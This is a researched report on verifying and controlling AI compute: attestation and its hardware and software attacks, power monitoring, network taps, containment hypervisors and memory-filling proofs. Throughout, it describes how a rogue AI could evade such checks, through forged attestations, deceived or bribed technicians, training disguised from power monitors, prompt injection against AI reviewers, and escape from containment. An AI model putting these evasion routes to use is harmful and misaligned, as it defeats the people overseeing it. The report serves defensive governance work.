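Most of this machinery protects the main processor, while training happens on the accelerators. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to its GPUs but requires a protected virtual machine on the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the verifier receives separate attestations from the processor and the GPU, and how the GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation chain is verified. According to *Confidential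 LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, but the next generation protects both.

Even with this mode, an Nvidia GPU keeps no record of its work that an outsider could rely on. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's usage counters. Nvidia can't see what a chip is doing after shipping it. Monfared and colleagues conclude that it is worth looking for checks that require no trusted hardware.

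### The record of software attacks

Researchers have broken each of the enclave systems at least once. In 2018, Foreshadow extracted the keys that SGX used for attestation by exploiting the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. In 2019, Plundervolt caused errors inside enclaves by using software to change the processor's voltage. Neither attack required physical access to the machine. Intel responded to both by updating firmware and the processor's internal code.

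Software attacks usually follow that pattern. Researchers find a flaw, the vendor fixes it and raises the version number, and verifiers can then reject reports from machines that haven't updated. A guard could tolerate this if the authority behind it updated quickly, but a rogue AI skilled at finding flaws could exploit a new one before anyone else knew about it.

Some flaws are in parts that nobody can update. Shen and Qin found a way to extract the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. With that secret, an attacker can forge a valid attestation report for any firmware version. The attack starts with a boot ROM weakness that AMD disclosed in 2021, then exploits a failure to protect the fuses against writing. AMD issued a security notice about the first flaw in May 2026. On the second, it replied that its internal expert saw no need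 for action, since the attack depended on a flaw already disclosed.

That reply seems reasonable for ordinary customers, who can avoid Milan machines or apply the fixes that still help. The problem is more serious for a scheme that depends on verifying what every machine is running. Whoever kept the register of guarded computers could no longer trust the signature of any Milan server whose owner might have extracted the secret, and the only complete remedy would be to replace the processors.

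Researchers have found flaws in the newest generations too. *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes a software-only attack in which the hypervisor can read and change a protected AMD virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The attack leaves the processor's memory protections partly uninitialised while passing the start-up checks. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered it together with SKYFALL, in which privileged software reads data from protected virtual machines. AMD has given the SKYFALL flaw an official vulnerability number. In a milder case in April, researchers showed that a malicious host could infer secrets from an Intel TDX machine's patterns of memory use. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent this.

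Forged reports are a much bigger problem for the proposal than leaked data. A guard may have few secrets worth stealing apart from its keys, but an outside authority that receives a forged report will believe a guard is running where there is none. Mior also requires control of the host but no physical access to the machine, so it would suit a rogue AI that had taken over an administrator's account.

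### Cheap hardware between the processor and its memory

The other large class of attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attacker needs physical access to install it and usually also needs control of the server's software. Until recently, published estimates of the equipment's cost were around $170,000, which made the attacks easy to dismiss, but the attacks have since become much cheaper.

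| Attack | Disclosed | Approximate cost of equipment | Protections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | $10 | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | up to $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory |
| DDRop | 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory |

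Unlike the other attacks, BadRAM tampers with the memory module itself. AMD responded by adding a check at start-up, which Battering RAM bypassed the following year. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it.

The TEE.fail attack did the most damage to attestation. In *Poster*, a short account of the attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe taking attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With one of those keys, they could sign a report for any software they liked, running unprotected on any processor. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so a verifier would have seen a GPU in confidential mode while the work ran outside it.

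*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes the attack closest to the case that matters for a guard. The attack makes the processor read old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to start a virtual machine with contents of their choice and overwrite its recorded fingerprint with that of an approved one. Intel's software then produced a valid report for it. An optional, stronger TDX mode doesn't prevent this forgery. Installing the attack device takes minutes and a single visit, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

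Most of these attacks exploit the same weakness. The processor encrypts identical data at the same address in the same way each time, and it can't verify that the data it reads back is the latest version. Early SGX on personal computers avoided both problems, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Designers gave up those safeguards to protect server memory, which can reach a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can fix the encryption in existing processors, so a fix will require new ones.

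### When the owner is the adversary

Intel and AMD both say that attacks of this kind are out of scope. After *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel told customers that the new research didn't change its position. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia takes the same line on advanced physical attacks. The vendors have a sensible argument for this. They designed these protections for customers who rent machines in somebody else's building. Such customers mostly fear software attacks by a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest administrator, and the cloud company already protects the hardware with fences, cameras and locked racks. Defending against physical attacks would make memory slower and more expensive for every customer, and a determined attacker with a good laboratory might still succeed.

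Asad and colleagues explain that the security model typically distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it to keep the building physically secure. A hospital renting a server from a large provider can accept that compromise. A guard meant to restrain the provider can't, because the provider is then the adversary, and it controls access to the building, can take as long as it needs, and can practise on its own spare machines.

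Neither the money nor the labour needed to cheat would then stop an owner who wanted to train in secret. The 3,200 accelerators needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would fill 400 servers, at eight per server. If the guard relied on Intel TDX and the owner fitted every server with a DDRop device, the parts would cost about $64,000, compared with roughly $110 million for the accelerators. At ten minutes a server, one technician could install them all in under two weeks. Nobody has tried this on hundreds of machines, though, and faults in some of them might reveal the cheating.

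Owners do attack their own chips, sometimes just to get more performance. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), presented at a hacker conference that September, describes how Krohn's group unlocked the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card whose computing power and memory Nvidia had restricted. The group recovered 64 gigabytes of memory and 200 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of an H100's speed. Like a guard, the restriction was a limit inside the chip that the manufacturer wanted and the owner didn't.

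Attestation offers more protection when the adversary is a rogue AI and the owner is on the guard's side. An AI agent inside a lab can't physically install an interposer, so it would have to bribe or deceive a technician, or get at the hardware before it arrived. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during transit or provisioning among the ways to gain access, which is a problem for a plan that assumes the hardware is safe during provisioning. But guarded buildings and careful deliveries can prevent most physical tampering, which leaves *Mior* and the attack on Milan as the more worrying kind. Present-day attestation gives little protection against a company or a state that wants to train in secret on its own machines.

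Revocation is one of two remedies in use, both of which have trouble with a hostile owner. After the TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations, Intel revoked the key behind them in November 2025, and verifiers with an up-to-date revocation list should now reject the bot's reports. That worked because the bot was public. An owner who extracted a key for private use wouldn't announce it, although a verifier might become suspicious if hundreds of machines reported under one identity.

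The other is to check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that several services now accept only processors in known, secure places, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. This makes sense if the organisation is honest, but attestation was supposed to remove the need to trust the owner. An outside inspector could vouch for the machines instead, but would have to visit the building regularly. Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure around the chip itself that disables the chip when somebody breaks in.

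### What a perfect report would leave out

Even if vendors fixed all of this, so that no one could forge a report or steal a key, a verifier would learn only about the machines that sent reports. An accelerator that never joined the scheme sends none, so the verifier could not tell from the reports that it exists. The chips that smugglers have moved into China, for example, would never have to produce a report.

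Factory records could narrow the gap, since a manufacturer knows how many chips it made and could give each one a serial number. An authority could then look for chips that had stopped reporting, but it would still have to find out whether each one was broken, in a warehouse or training a model in another country. Some attestation options make counting harder. AMD lets cloud companies sign reports with a key that doesn't identify the individual chip, because some of them prefer not to reveal it.

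A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. An attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. A guard scheme could have the same problem if a compliant server supplied the report for one that had no guard.

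Even a report from the right machine identifies the software without showing what it is used for. The fingerprint covers only what loaded at the start, so it misses files that arrive later, changes made while the machine is running, and break-ins after the report. An approved training program has the same fingerprint whether a customer uses it to improve a translation model or a thief uses it to remove the refusals from a stolen model, because the model and the data arrive after the measurement.

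## Deciding which work may run on a chip

A guard has to examine the job itself to tell a customer improving a translation model from a thief retraining a stolen one. How closely it must look depends on what the rules forbid. The guard can enforce a limit on the size of training runs with little more than counting, but a ban on removing a model's refusals requires a person or an AI to judge what the training data would do to the model.

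### From a request to a verdict

Suppose a customer asks to use 512 of the data centre's 10,000 accelerators for two weeks to fine-tune a model. Before anything runs, the guard has the customer's name and payment details, the number of chips, the length of the booking and the stated purpose. These details are enough to apply some rules. At the speed assumed earlier, 512 chips would do about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in two weeks, so this job can't reach 10^25 FLOP unless it is part of something larger.

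Once the job starts, the guard can collect more evidence: the instructions sent to the chips, the traffic between them, the contents of their memory and the power they draw. It then has to decide whether the job is permitted, and many jobs will be hard to classify. The guard also has to keep checking while the job runs, because the customer may load different data later.

Once the guard has classified a job, it can admit it, slow it, stop it or report it to a person. Slowing a doubtful job limits the damage if the job is rogue, and disrupts it less than stopping it would if the job is legitimate. Stopping a training run by mistake mostly wastes time, since runs save their state regularly, but 3,200 chips at $3 per chip per hour cost $9,600 for every hour they stand idle. Stopping a live service that a hospital depends on could do far more harm. Reporting a job avoids these problems but leaves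 the job running until somebody reads the report.

### Rules that a chip can apply by itself

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most detailed design for enforcing fixed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits between an accelerator and everything else and can inspect the data and instructions passing through. The tamper-detecting enclosure described earlier would hold both chips and wipe their secret keys if somebody broke in.

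An owner could use the guarantee processor only to prove facts about past work, such as that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The processor could also block work that broke the rules. Under the strictest control, the accelerator would need a signed operating licence that expired after a set time. An expiring licence is more reliable than an off switch because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a shutdown message. If the owner switched off the guarantee processor and kept using the accelerators, they would still stop when their licences expired, provided the enclosure stayed intact.

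When chips exchange results, a simple running total of FLOP can count the same operations twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and passes its result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and passes the result back, chip A's total would reach 5,000, although the chips did only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. The processor sends the whole list with the data, and the receiving processor keeps the higher figure for each chip. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that accelerators normally exchange. Data from outside the system could contain the results of earlier, uncounted training, so an auditor would have to approve large transfers or the processor would have to delay them.

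Rules can also reduce the number of decisions. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always run certain work without a licence, such as answering users' questions with an approved model or running anything on a cluster too small to be dangerous. Most chips that only serve models might then never need a licence. But an approval that nobody can withdraw is risky, because people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release.

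David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEGs, originally wanted chips to apply an agreed set of rules automatically, without reporting their location or activity to any authority. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. One reason is that a chip can't observe malicious intent. A search for vulnerabilities in software can be the same computation whether the customer means to repair them or exploit them. Developers also can't yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check.

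Fixed rules work best for things that engineers can count, such as operations, chips and connections. They produce few false alarms if the count is accurate, and nobody has to read the customer's data. They would do little about the small fine-tuning jobs that can remove a model's refusals, because any limit low enough to catch those would also catch a huge number of harmless jobs.

### Customer checks and divided runs

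Forty jobs like the one for 512 chips would add up to 10^25 FLOP. Each would fall below a limit set at that level, so the limit does little unless somebody can recognise that the jobs are parts of the same run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare the problem to money laundering, in which criminals divide a large payment into sums too small for a bank to report. A trainer could similarly divide a run into consecutive or simultaneous parts across several accounts or cloud companies, or disguise it as another kind of work.

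Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies combine records they mostly already have. These include the hardware a customer booked and for how long, the traffic in and out, the energy used and, at some companies, how busy each chip was. The parts of a split training run must exchange the model or updates to it, so they should leave related patterns in those records. The company would report large jobs to a central body under a customer identifier instead of a name, and would not have to hand over the customer's code or data.

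The identifier is useful only if it corresponds to a real customer. Banks have "know your customer" rules for this, and Seferis and Fist assume that cloud companies can run a similar scheme using names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers. These checks can show who is responsible for a job, which no measurement of a chip can do. They should be most useful for large runs. A company has good reason to investigate a new customer who wants to spend $21 million, and that customer will have trouble inventing a believable business history. A thorough check could cost more than a job priced at a few hundred dollars.

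Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical, but their assumptions suit frontier training better than the smaller runs that matter here. They assume fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run. Many more could host 3,200 accelerators, because owners outside the five largest companies have millions of chips. Sharing reports across countries would also need an agreement that doesn't yet exist.

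They aim to delay a rogue trainer, since they don't think anyone can make training a frontier model impossible. They count the scheme as effectively safe if a run that normally takes about 100 days would take three years or more, because the frontier would have moved on by then. For dangers that don't depend on matching the frontier, such as help with building a biological weapon, the delay would only give defenders more time to prepare.

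None of this covers a lab's own agents, which don't rent computing hardware. The lab would need equivalent internal records linking every job to the person who approved it and the budget that paid for it. Even then, an agent with legitimate access could request a rogue training job that looked like ordinary research.

### Measuring power from outside

All these records come from systems that the operator controls, but an inspector can attach a separate power meter to a cable on an existing machine. The operator's software can change how much power the chip draws, but it can't change the meter's reading afterwards.

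*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether such a meter could reveal hidden training. The November study used one Nvidia H200 and a small language model with 168 million parameters. A current probe on the chip's supply cable took about 200,000 readings a second over 23.4 hours of recording. The operator had declared idling, reading prompts and generating text as the permitted work. Kimpson also recorded training done openly and under five disguises, such as alternating it with text generation or running the two side by side.

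Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and trained the detector, an isolation forest, only on permitted work. An isolation forest repeatedly splits data at random and treats a window as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Kimpson set the threshold for flagging a window using separate recordings of permitted work, so that 5% of their windows exceeded it. In continuous monitoring, the detector raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows.

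The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under all five disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid periods of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes within text generation. The monitor detected all 188 periods that could be scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is far too little evidence for a reliable rate, and a data centre could respond only when many neighbouring chips raised alarms together, since a large run needs many chips. But the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. Text generation took up less than half an hour and caused no alarms, but so short a test can't rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour per chip.

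An alarm means only that the chip's current didn't resemble the declared work, not that somebody is training a model. Undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. This would be acceptable in a building that served a few known models, where the operator could declare everything. In a public cloud, where customers run whatever they like, the monitor would raise alarms constantly unless every customer declared every kind of work in advance and the inspector recorded an example of each.

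Those recordings are the method's weakest point. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector could hardly miss. Corrupted recordings were much more dangerous. If they contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising false alarms during permitted work, so an inspector would see nothing wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings being made and later test the monitor with work it should flag. Testing with open training isn't always enough, because a damaged monitor may still detect it but miss training that is better hidden.

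Detectors that learn from examples of training avoid some of these problems but can miss unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson describes two detectors from earlier in 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, that were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests. Their detection rates fell below 50% against some disguises that were missing from their training data, although Gargiulo and Kulp restored theirs to at least 98% with a second test.

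An analysis from October is much less encouraging about what power can prove. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how many hidden operations a meter could rule out if the operator did everything possible to mislead it. The total energy E that the meter records is

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

Here C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the average energy per operation of each kind, and E_0 is everything else, such as power that the chip uses while idle. The inspector knows E and C_d but has only a range for each of the other costs. The largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading allows is therefore

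C_h = [(r_max − r_min) × C_d + ΔE_0] / r_h

where r_max and r_min are the ends of the range for declared work, ΔE_0 is the uncertainty about the remaining energy, and r_h takes its lowest possible value. On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that declared operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the numbers involved, and that hidden ones could cost as little as 0.51. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

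Under both limits, the most work that could be hidden is 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in the same period at the declared numerical precision. The figure can exceed 1 because less precise arithmetic runs faster. This is an upper bound that real schedules may not reach, but the researchers built a schedule that hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity while using no more total energy than honest work could have used.

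If the inspector could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, the bound would fall to about 0.34. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power, it would fall to 0.059. But Kimpson and colleagues know of no way for an inspector to observe the clock independently today. If the lowest figure applied to a whole site, which they don't claim, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators could still hide as much work as 5,900 of them could do, enough for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP.

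The two results are compatible because the studies used the power readings differently. The November detector looked for changes in the current over fractions of a second, which can reveal training because it has a recognisable rhythm. The October analysis used only total energy to assess how much work was done. It also considered a much more capable operator, whereas none of the five disguises in the November study adapted to the detector. Power monitoring therefore looks promising for catching careless or moderately careful training on chips whose permitted work is simple and known. It can't yet show that a determined owner has run only the permitted work.

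### Recording traffic now and checking it later

An inspector who can't judge every job as it happens can require tamper-proof evidence, then check a sample of it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes doing this with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The design is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, meant for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China.

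A tap would sit on the link between a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators and the outside world. It would turn each batch of traffic into a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that measured boot uses, and send only the hash to the inspector. The operator would keep the traffic. Later, the inspector could pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching traffic. The operator couldn't do this if it had altered or lost the traffic.

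The operator would reveal the chosen traffic only inside an isolated room in its own data centre. Machines belonging to the operator, the inspector and a third party would each rebuild the job, rerun it, compare the result with the record and check whether the job broke the rules. They would have to agree before any answer left the room, and the answer would normally be limited to a pass for the sample or a list of suspicious hashes. Because this method does not need a chip that both sides trust, it avoids most of the trouble with attestation. It depends instead on guards, cameras and inspections to make sure nobody has bypassed a tap.

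Random sampling makes the work manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the inspector checks 3,000 records and finds none false, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.10% of all the records are false. The same number of checks gives this bound however many records there are, whether they cover one building or a continent.

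Even a bound of 0.10% allows for up to 52,000 chips in a stock of 52 million. The table's figures are for an ideal system in which every record covers an equal amount of chip time, the records cover the entire stock, and checks always detect false records.

| Clean checks | Share that could still be false, at 95% confidence | Equivalent number of chips | 90-day runs of 10^25 FLOP they could support |
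|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 515,000 | 161 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 156,000 | 49 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 52,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15,600 | 5 |
| 49,000 | 0.006% | 3,200 | 1 |

Even the number of checks in the last row is practical. An inspector making 3,000 checks a day would have an even chance of finding a single run of 3,200 chips within about four days. The ideal conditions are harder to meet. If a check recognises only half of all violations, the number of checks needed doubles, and no amount of sampling can find a chip that isn't in the scheme.

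Cankaya's taps are also better suited to monitoring the running of models than their training. A request to a chatbot and its answer both cross the tapped link, but chips that are training together exchange most of their data inside the group. To monitor training, the inspector would have to put the whole cluster behind the taps or tap its much faster internal links, which may not be practical. Hidden training inside the group might send out very little traffic to sample. Cankaya would therefore also compare the declared work with the machines' capacity, to look for unaccounted time or memory, and possibly send the machines challenges to verify what their memory held.

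The system is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya hopes that operators could add it to existing data centres within weeks or months, though some parts, including the secure version of the taps, still need engineering. Sampling would then deter a company or state that had something to lose by being caught, but it would deter a rogue AI much less. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down anyway would lose little if an auditor found its training run four days after the run began. The audit is useful against such an AI only if it quickly leads somebody to stop the job.

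### Controlling what a running model can reach

The designs so far are meant to detect forbidden computation. The trouble in July came from the systems that OpenAI's agents reached while doing work OpenAI had assigned, so a detector of unauthorised training would not have stopped them.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for controlling AI models. An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it controls, and traces of its activity can leak to them. Guillotine would run the AI model and the hypervisor on different processor cores with separate memory. The hypervisor could pause the model's cores, inspect and change their memory, or cut their power, but those cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The model could use a GPU, a disk or the network only through the hypervisor, which could record or refuse each request.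 The model couldn't add new program code while it was running.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works normally under supervision. The second restricts its connections and the third cuts them off, while leaving its memory available for inspection. At the fourth, the system powers down and physically disconnects its cables. The fifth damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the machines, for example by fire or flooding. Seven administrators would oversee the system. Any three could tighten the isolation, but relaxing it would take five, so a model that had deceived two or three of them couldn't get itself released. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lost contact, the system would go offline automatically.

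Guillotine is a design that needs new processors, and it is meant to contain a finished model that tries to escape. Someone who rents chips to train a model poses a different problem, but a guard could use similar controls to limit what a training job can reach. For instance, it could prevent the job from loading model weights from an unapproved source or sending finished weights elsewhere. The guard would then have to guess less about what the training was for.

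The Guillotine design deliberately leaves out the hardest decision, which is whether a model is behaving badly. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector of bad behaviour as a "black box", a separate component that receives observations and returns a verdict. They sketch several possibilities, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs and methods that examine its internal activity. Guillotine could enforce a guard's decisions very firmly, including the wrong ones.

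### An AI that reads the work

An AI guard could fill that gap by examining a job's content as well as its size. A thief training a stolen model to stop refusing requests might need only eight chips for two days. The job would use few FLOPs and draw about as much power as any other fine-tuning job, and a random audit would probably miss it. But the training data might consist of thousands of dangerous requests with helpful answers, and a language model that read a few dozen of them could tell what they were likely to teach.

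Petrie and Aarne suggest running a language model beside the accelerator to review the accelerator's instructions and usage statistics and look for attempts to disguise the work. Running the model locally can give the customer some assurance that it isn't sending the data elsewhere. They also suggest that an improved version could reread old logs, so anyone who deceived the current model would have to worry about being caught by a later one.

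Researchers have built early versions. Cankaya describes an inspector by Hausenloy and Li, based on Anthropic's Claude. It reads measurements such as power, memory use and temperature, then judges whether a chip is training or running a model and how large that model is. It also reports its confidence and the signals it used. In another system, Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files but can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

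Unlike a fixed rule, such a guard could deal with a disguise that nobody had anticipated. It could ask a customer why a job described as weather forecasting was loading the weights of a language model. Human auditors can do this too, and probably better in difficult cases, but they can't read every job before it starts. A guard could also combine pieces of evidence that wouldn't individually justify stopping a job, such as a new customer, an unusual electrical current and an unexplained upload.

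The AI reviewer still could not observe intent. It could mistake a safety researcher for a criminal, because both may train on dangerous material, and a patient criminal could give it a plausible explanation. Unlike a FLOP counter, it could also be influenced by the material it read. Cankaya lists resistance to prompt injection, in which text in the material acts as an instruction to the AI reading it, among the requirements researchers still have to meet.

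The AI guard intrudes most on privacy where it is most useful. Customer checks show who is training, and meters show roughly what kind of work is running, but to judge the purpose of a fine-tuning job, the guard has to read the data, which might be patients' records, unpublished research or a rival company's source code. It would also need access to the encrypted virtual machines that customers use to keep out the cloud company. Processing everything locally and restricting the guard's answer to one word would help, but the customer would still have to trust that the guard can't send anything more. Even a one-word answer reveals something, and a dishonest guard could choose its questions to learn more each time. Cankaya proposes limiting how often the inspecting machines may fail or disagree, because a deliberate fault can also leak information.

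False alarms follow from simple arithmetic. If q is the share of jobs that are forbidden, d the chance that the guard catches one and a the chance that it wrongly flags a permitted job, then the share of alarms that are real is

q × d / [q × d + (1 − q) × a]

Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose that one job in a million is forbidden, and that the guard catches every forbidden job but wrongly flags one permitted job in a thousand. Each million jobs would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. If a person needed half an hour to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 500 hours, or a day's work for more than 60 people. The reviewers would soon come to expect any alarm to be false.

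An honest customer might also find it hard to prove its innocence, because the proof could be the data it wanted to keep secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the customer could reproduce the false alarm with a harmless job. The stakes are higher in an agreement between states. A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that changed a bit in memory, and Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the parties treated every fault as a violation. Kimpson compares a power alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish guilt.

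The guard would also use computing power. If it took 1% of every accelerator, guarding a stock equivalent to 52 million H100s would use the equivalent of 520,000 of them. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate an added cost of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulation required it.

Because of these drawbacks, an AI shouldn't read every job. Simpler checks could clear most of them by confirming that a job is on an approved list, stays under a FLOP limit, comes from a known customer and has a power reading that matches the declaration. The AI would read the rest and could hold a doubtful job for perhaps an hour until a person decided. For runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, the AI would add fairly little besides speed to good counting, customer checks and audits. It would add much more for small fine-tuning jobs, but those are also the most numerous and the easiest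 to move to an unguarded chip.

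## Filling a machine so that no hidden work fits

Customer checks, power meters, network taps and AI reviewers are all used to find out what a chip is doing. Filling the chip's memory avoids the need to know. If every byte holds data that a verifier chose, there is no room for a hidden program's code, model or training data. The hard part is convincing someone who doesn't trust the machine that its memory is full.

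### Proofs of secure erasure

Engineers first worked on this problem for devices far smaller than AI accelerators. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to install new software on cheap wireless sensors that might already be infected. Malware could misreport what is in a sensor's memory, so the verifier overwrites all of it. The verifier sends as many random bits as the writable memory can hold, and the device sends them all back after the last one arrives. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit must have stored every bit, which leaves no room for the malware.

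Sending all the data back is slow, but the device can return a short, carefully chosen checksum instead. An ordinary hash would fail, because malware could update the hash as each piece of data arrived and then discard the piece. Perito and Tsudik use a checksum that needs a secret key, which is the last part of the random data. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to keep all the data that came before. On a test sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28.

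They also found a way to install the new software without a second large transfer. The verifier encrypts the software, which makes it look random, and fills the device's memory with the result. After the device proves that it holds all of this data, the verifier sends the decryption key. An operator could install a guard on a new machine the same way, and no earlier software would survive in the memory that the guard and its data filled.

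The proof depends on several assumptions. The device needs a little read-only memory for the program that receives the data and answers the verifier. The hardware must be unaltered, and Perito and Tsudik note that no software method can work if it isn't. The verifier must also know how much memory there is. A verifier that trusted the official specifications of the Nvidia mining card that Krohn's group unlocked would have missed the memory that Nvidia had disabled. A GPU server has several other places to hide data, including its main memory, its disks and its management controller's storage. The controller's storage is probably too small for a useful language model but big enough for malware that could fetch one later.

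### One accelerator, then thousands

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Suppose a verifier fills it with random data and then requests blocks chosen at random. To hide a model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each, a cheater needs 8 gigabytes and must discard a tenth of the data. Each request then has a one in ten chance of hitting a missing block, so 44 requests catch the cheater 99% of the time. If the cheater hides only 80 megabytes, or 0.1% of the memory, the verifier needs about 4,600 requests for the same confidence. At a tenth of a millisecond each, those would take less than half a second.

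Small gaps add up across many chips. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights and the running figures used to adjust them, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1.6 terabytes. If 1% of the memory on each of 3,200 chips were hidden, the total would be 2.6 terabytes. The model would fit in that space, though training would be extremely slow because the chips would constantly be fetching pieces of the model from one another.

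The verifier can also pool its questions across chips. If each of the 3,200 chips hides 1%, asking each a single question will almost certainly expose at least one of them. If each hides only 0.1%, one question per chip still finds a missing block about 96% of the time. Pooling therefore makes a large hidden run easier to detect than a small job on a single server.

### Why the answers need a time limit

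A machine with a network connection could store the random data on a second computer, forward the verifier's questions to that computer, and keep its own memory for the hidden job. Perito and Tsudik ruled this out by assuming that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test, and suggested jamming its radio to enforce this.

Fourteen years later, *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaced isolation with a time limit. The verifier asks for one random block at a time and rejects any answer that arrives after a short deadline. A distant helper can plan with the device between questions, but after a question is asked, there isn't time to forward it and get an answer back. In their example, a device has 100 kilobytes of memory and the malware needs at least 6. After 112 rounds, the malware has at most a one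 in a thousand chance of surviving, if the attacker never guesses.

Bursuc and colleagues also avoid sending the full quantity of random data. The verifier sends a short seed, which the device uses to generate enough data to fill its memory. If each block could be computed quickly from the seed, a cheating device could keep only the seed and regenerate whichever block the verifier asked for. In their scheme, the device therefore computes each block by hashing earlier ones, in a pattern that makes a missing block slow to reconstruct. A cheating device would have to compute a long series of hashes one after another, so its answer would be late.

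The pattern also lets an honest device generate the data with hardly any working space beyond the memory it is filling, so the verifier has to leave very little free space that a cheating device could use. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the security proof for one earlier scheme guaranteed the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

### Filling an AI cluster

The draft for an agreement between rival states that relies on network taps also includes an optional memory challenge for AI data centres. An inspector would fill all the memory and disks in a pod, the group of accelerators behind a tap, with random data and then ask timed questions about it. Filling the working memory would take tens of minutes, limited by how fast the inspector could send the data or the machines could generate it. Filling the disks would take hours, but if the inspector skipped them, a rogue could store a half-trained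 model there until the test was over.

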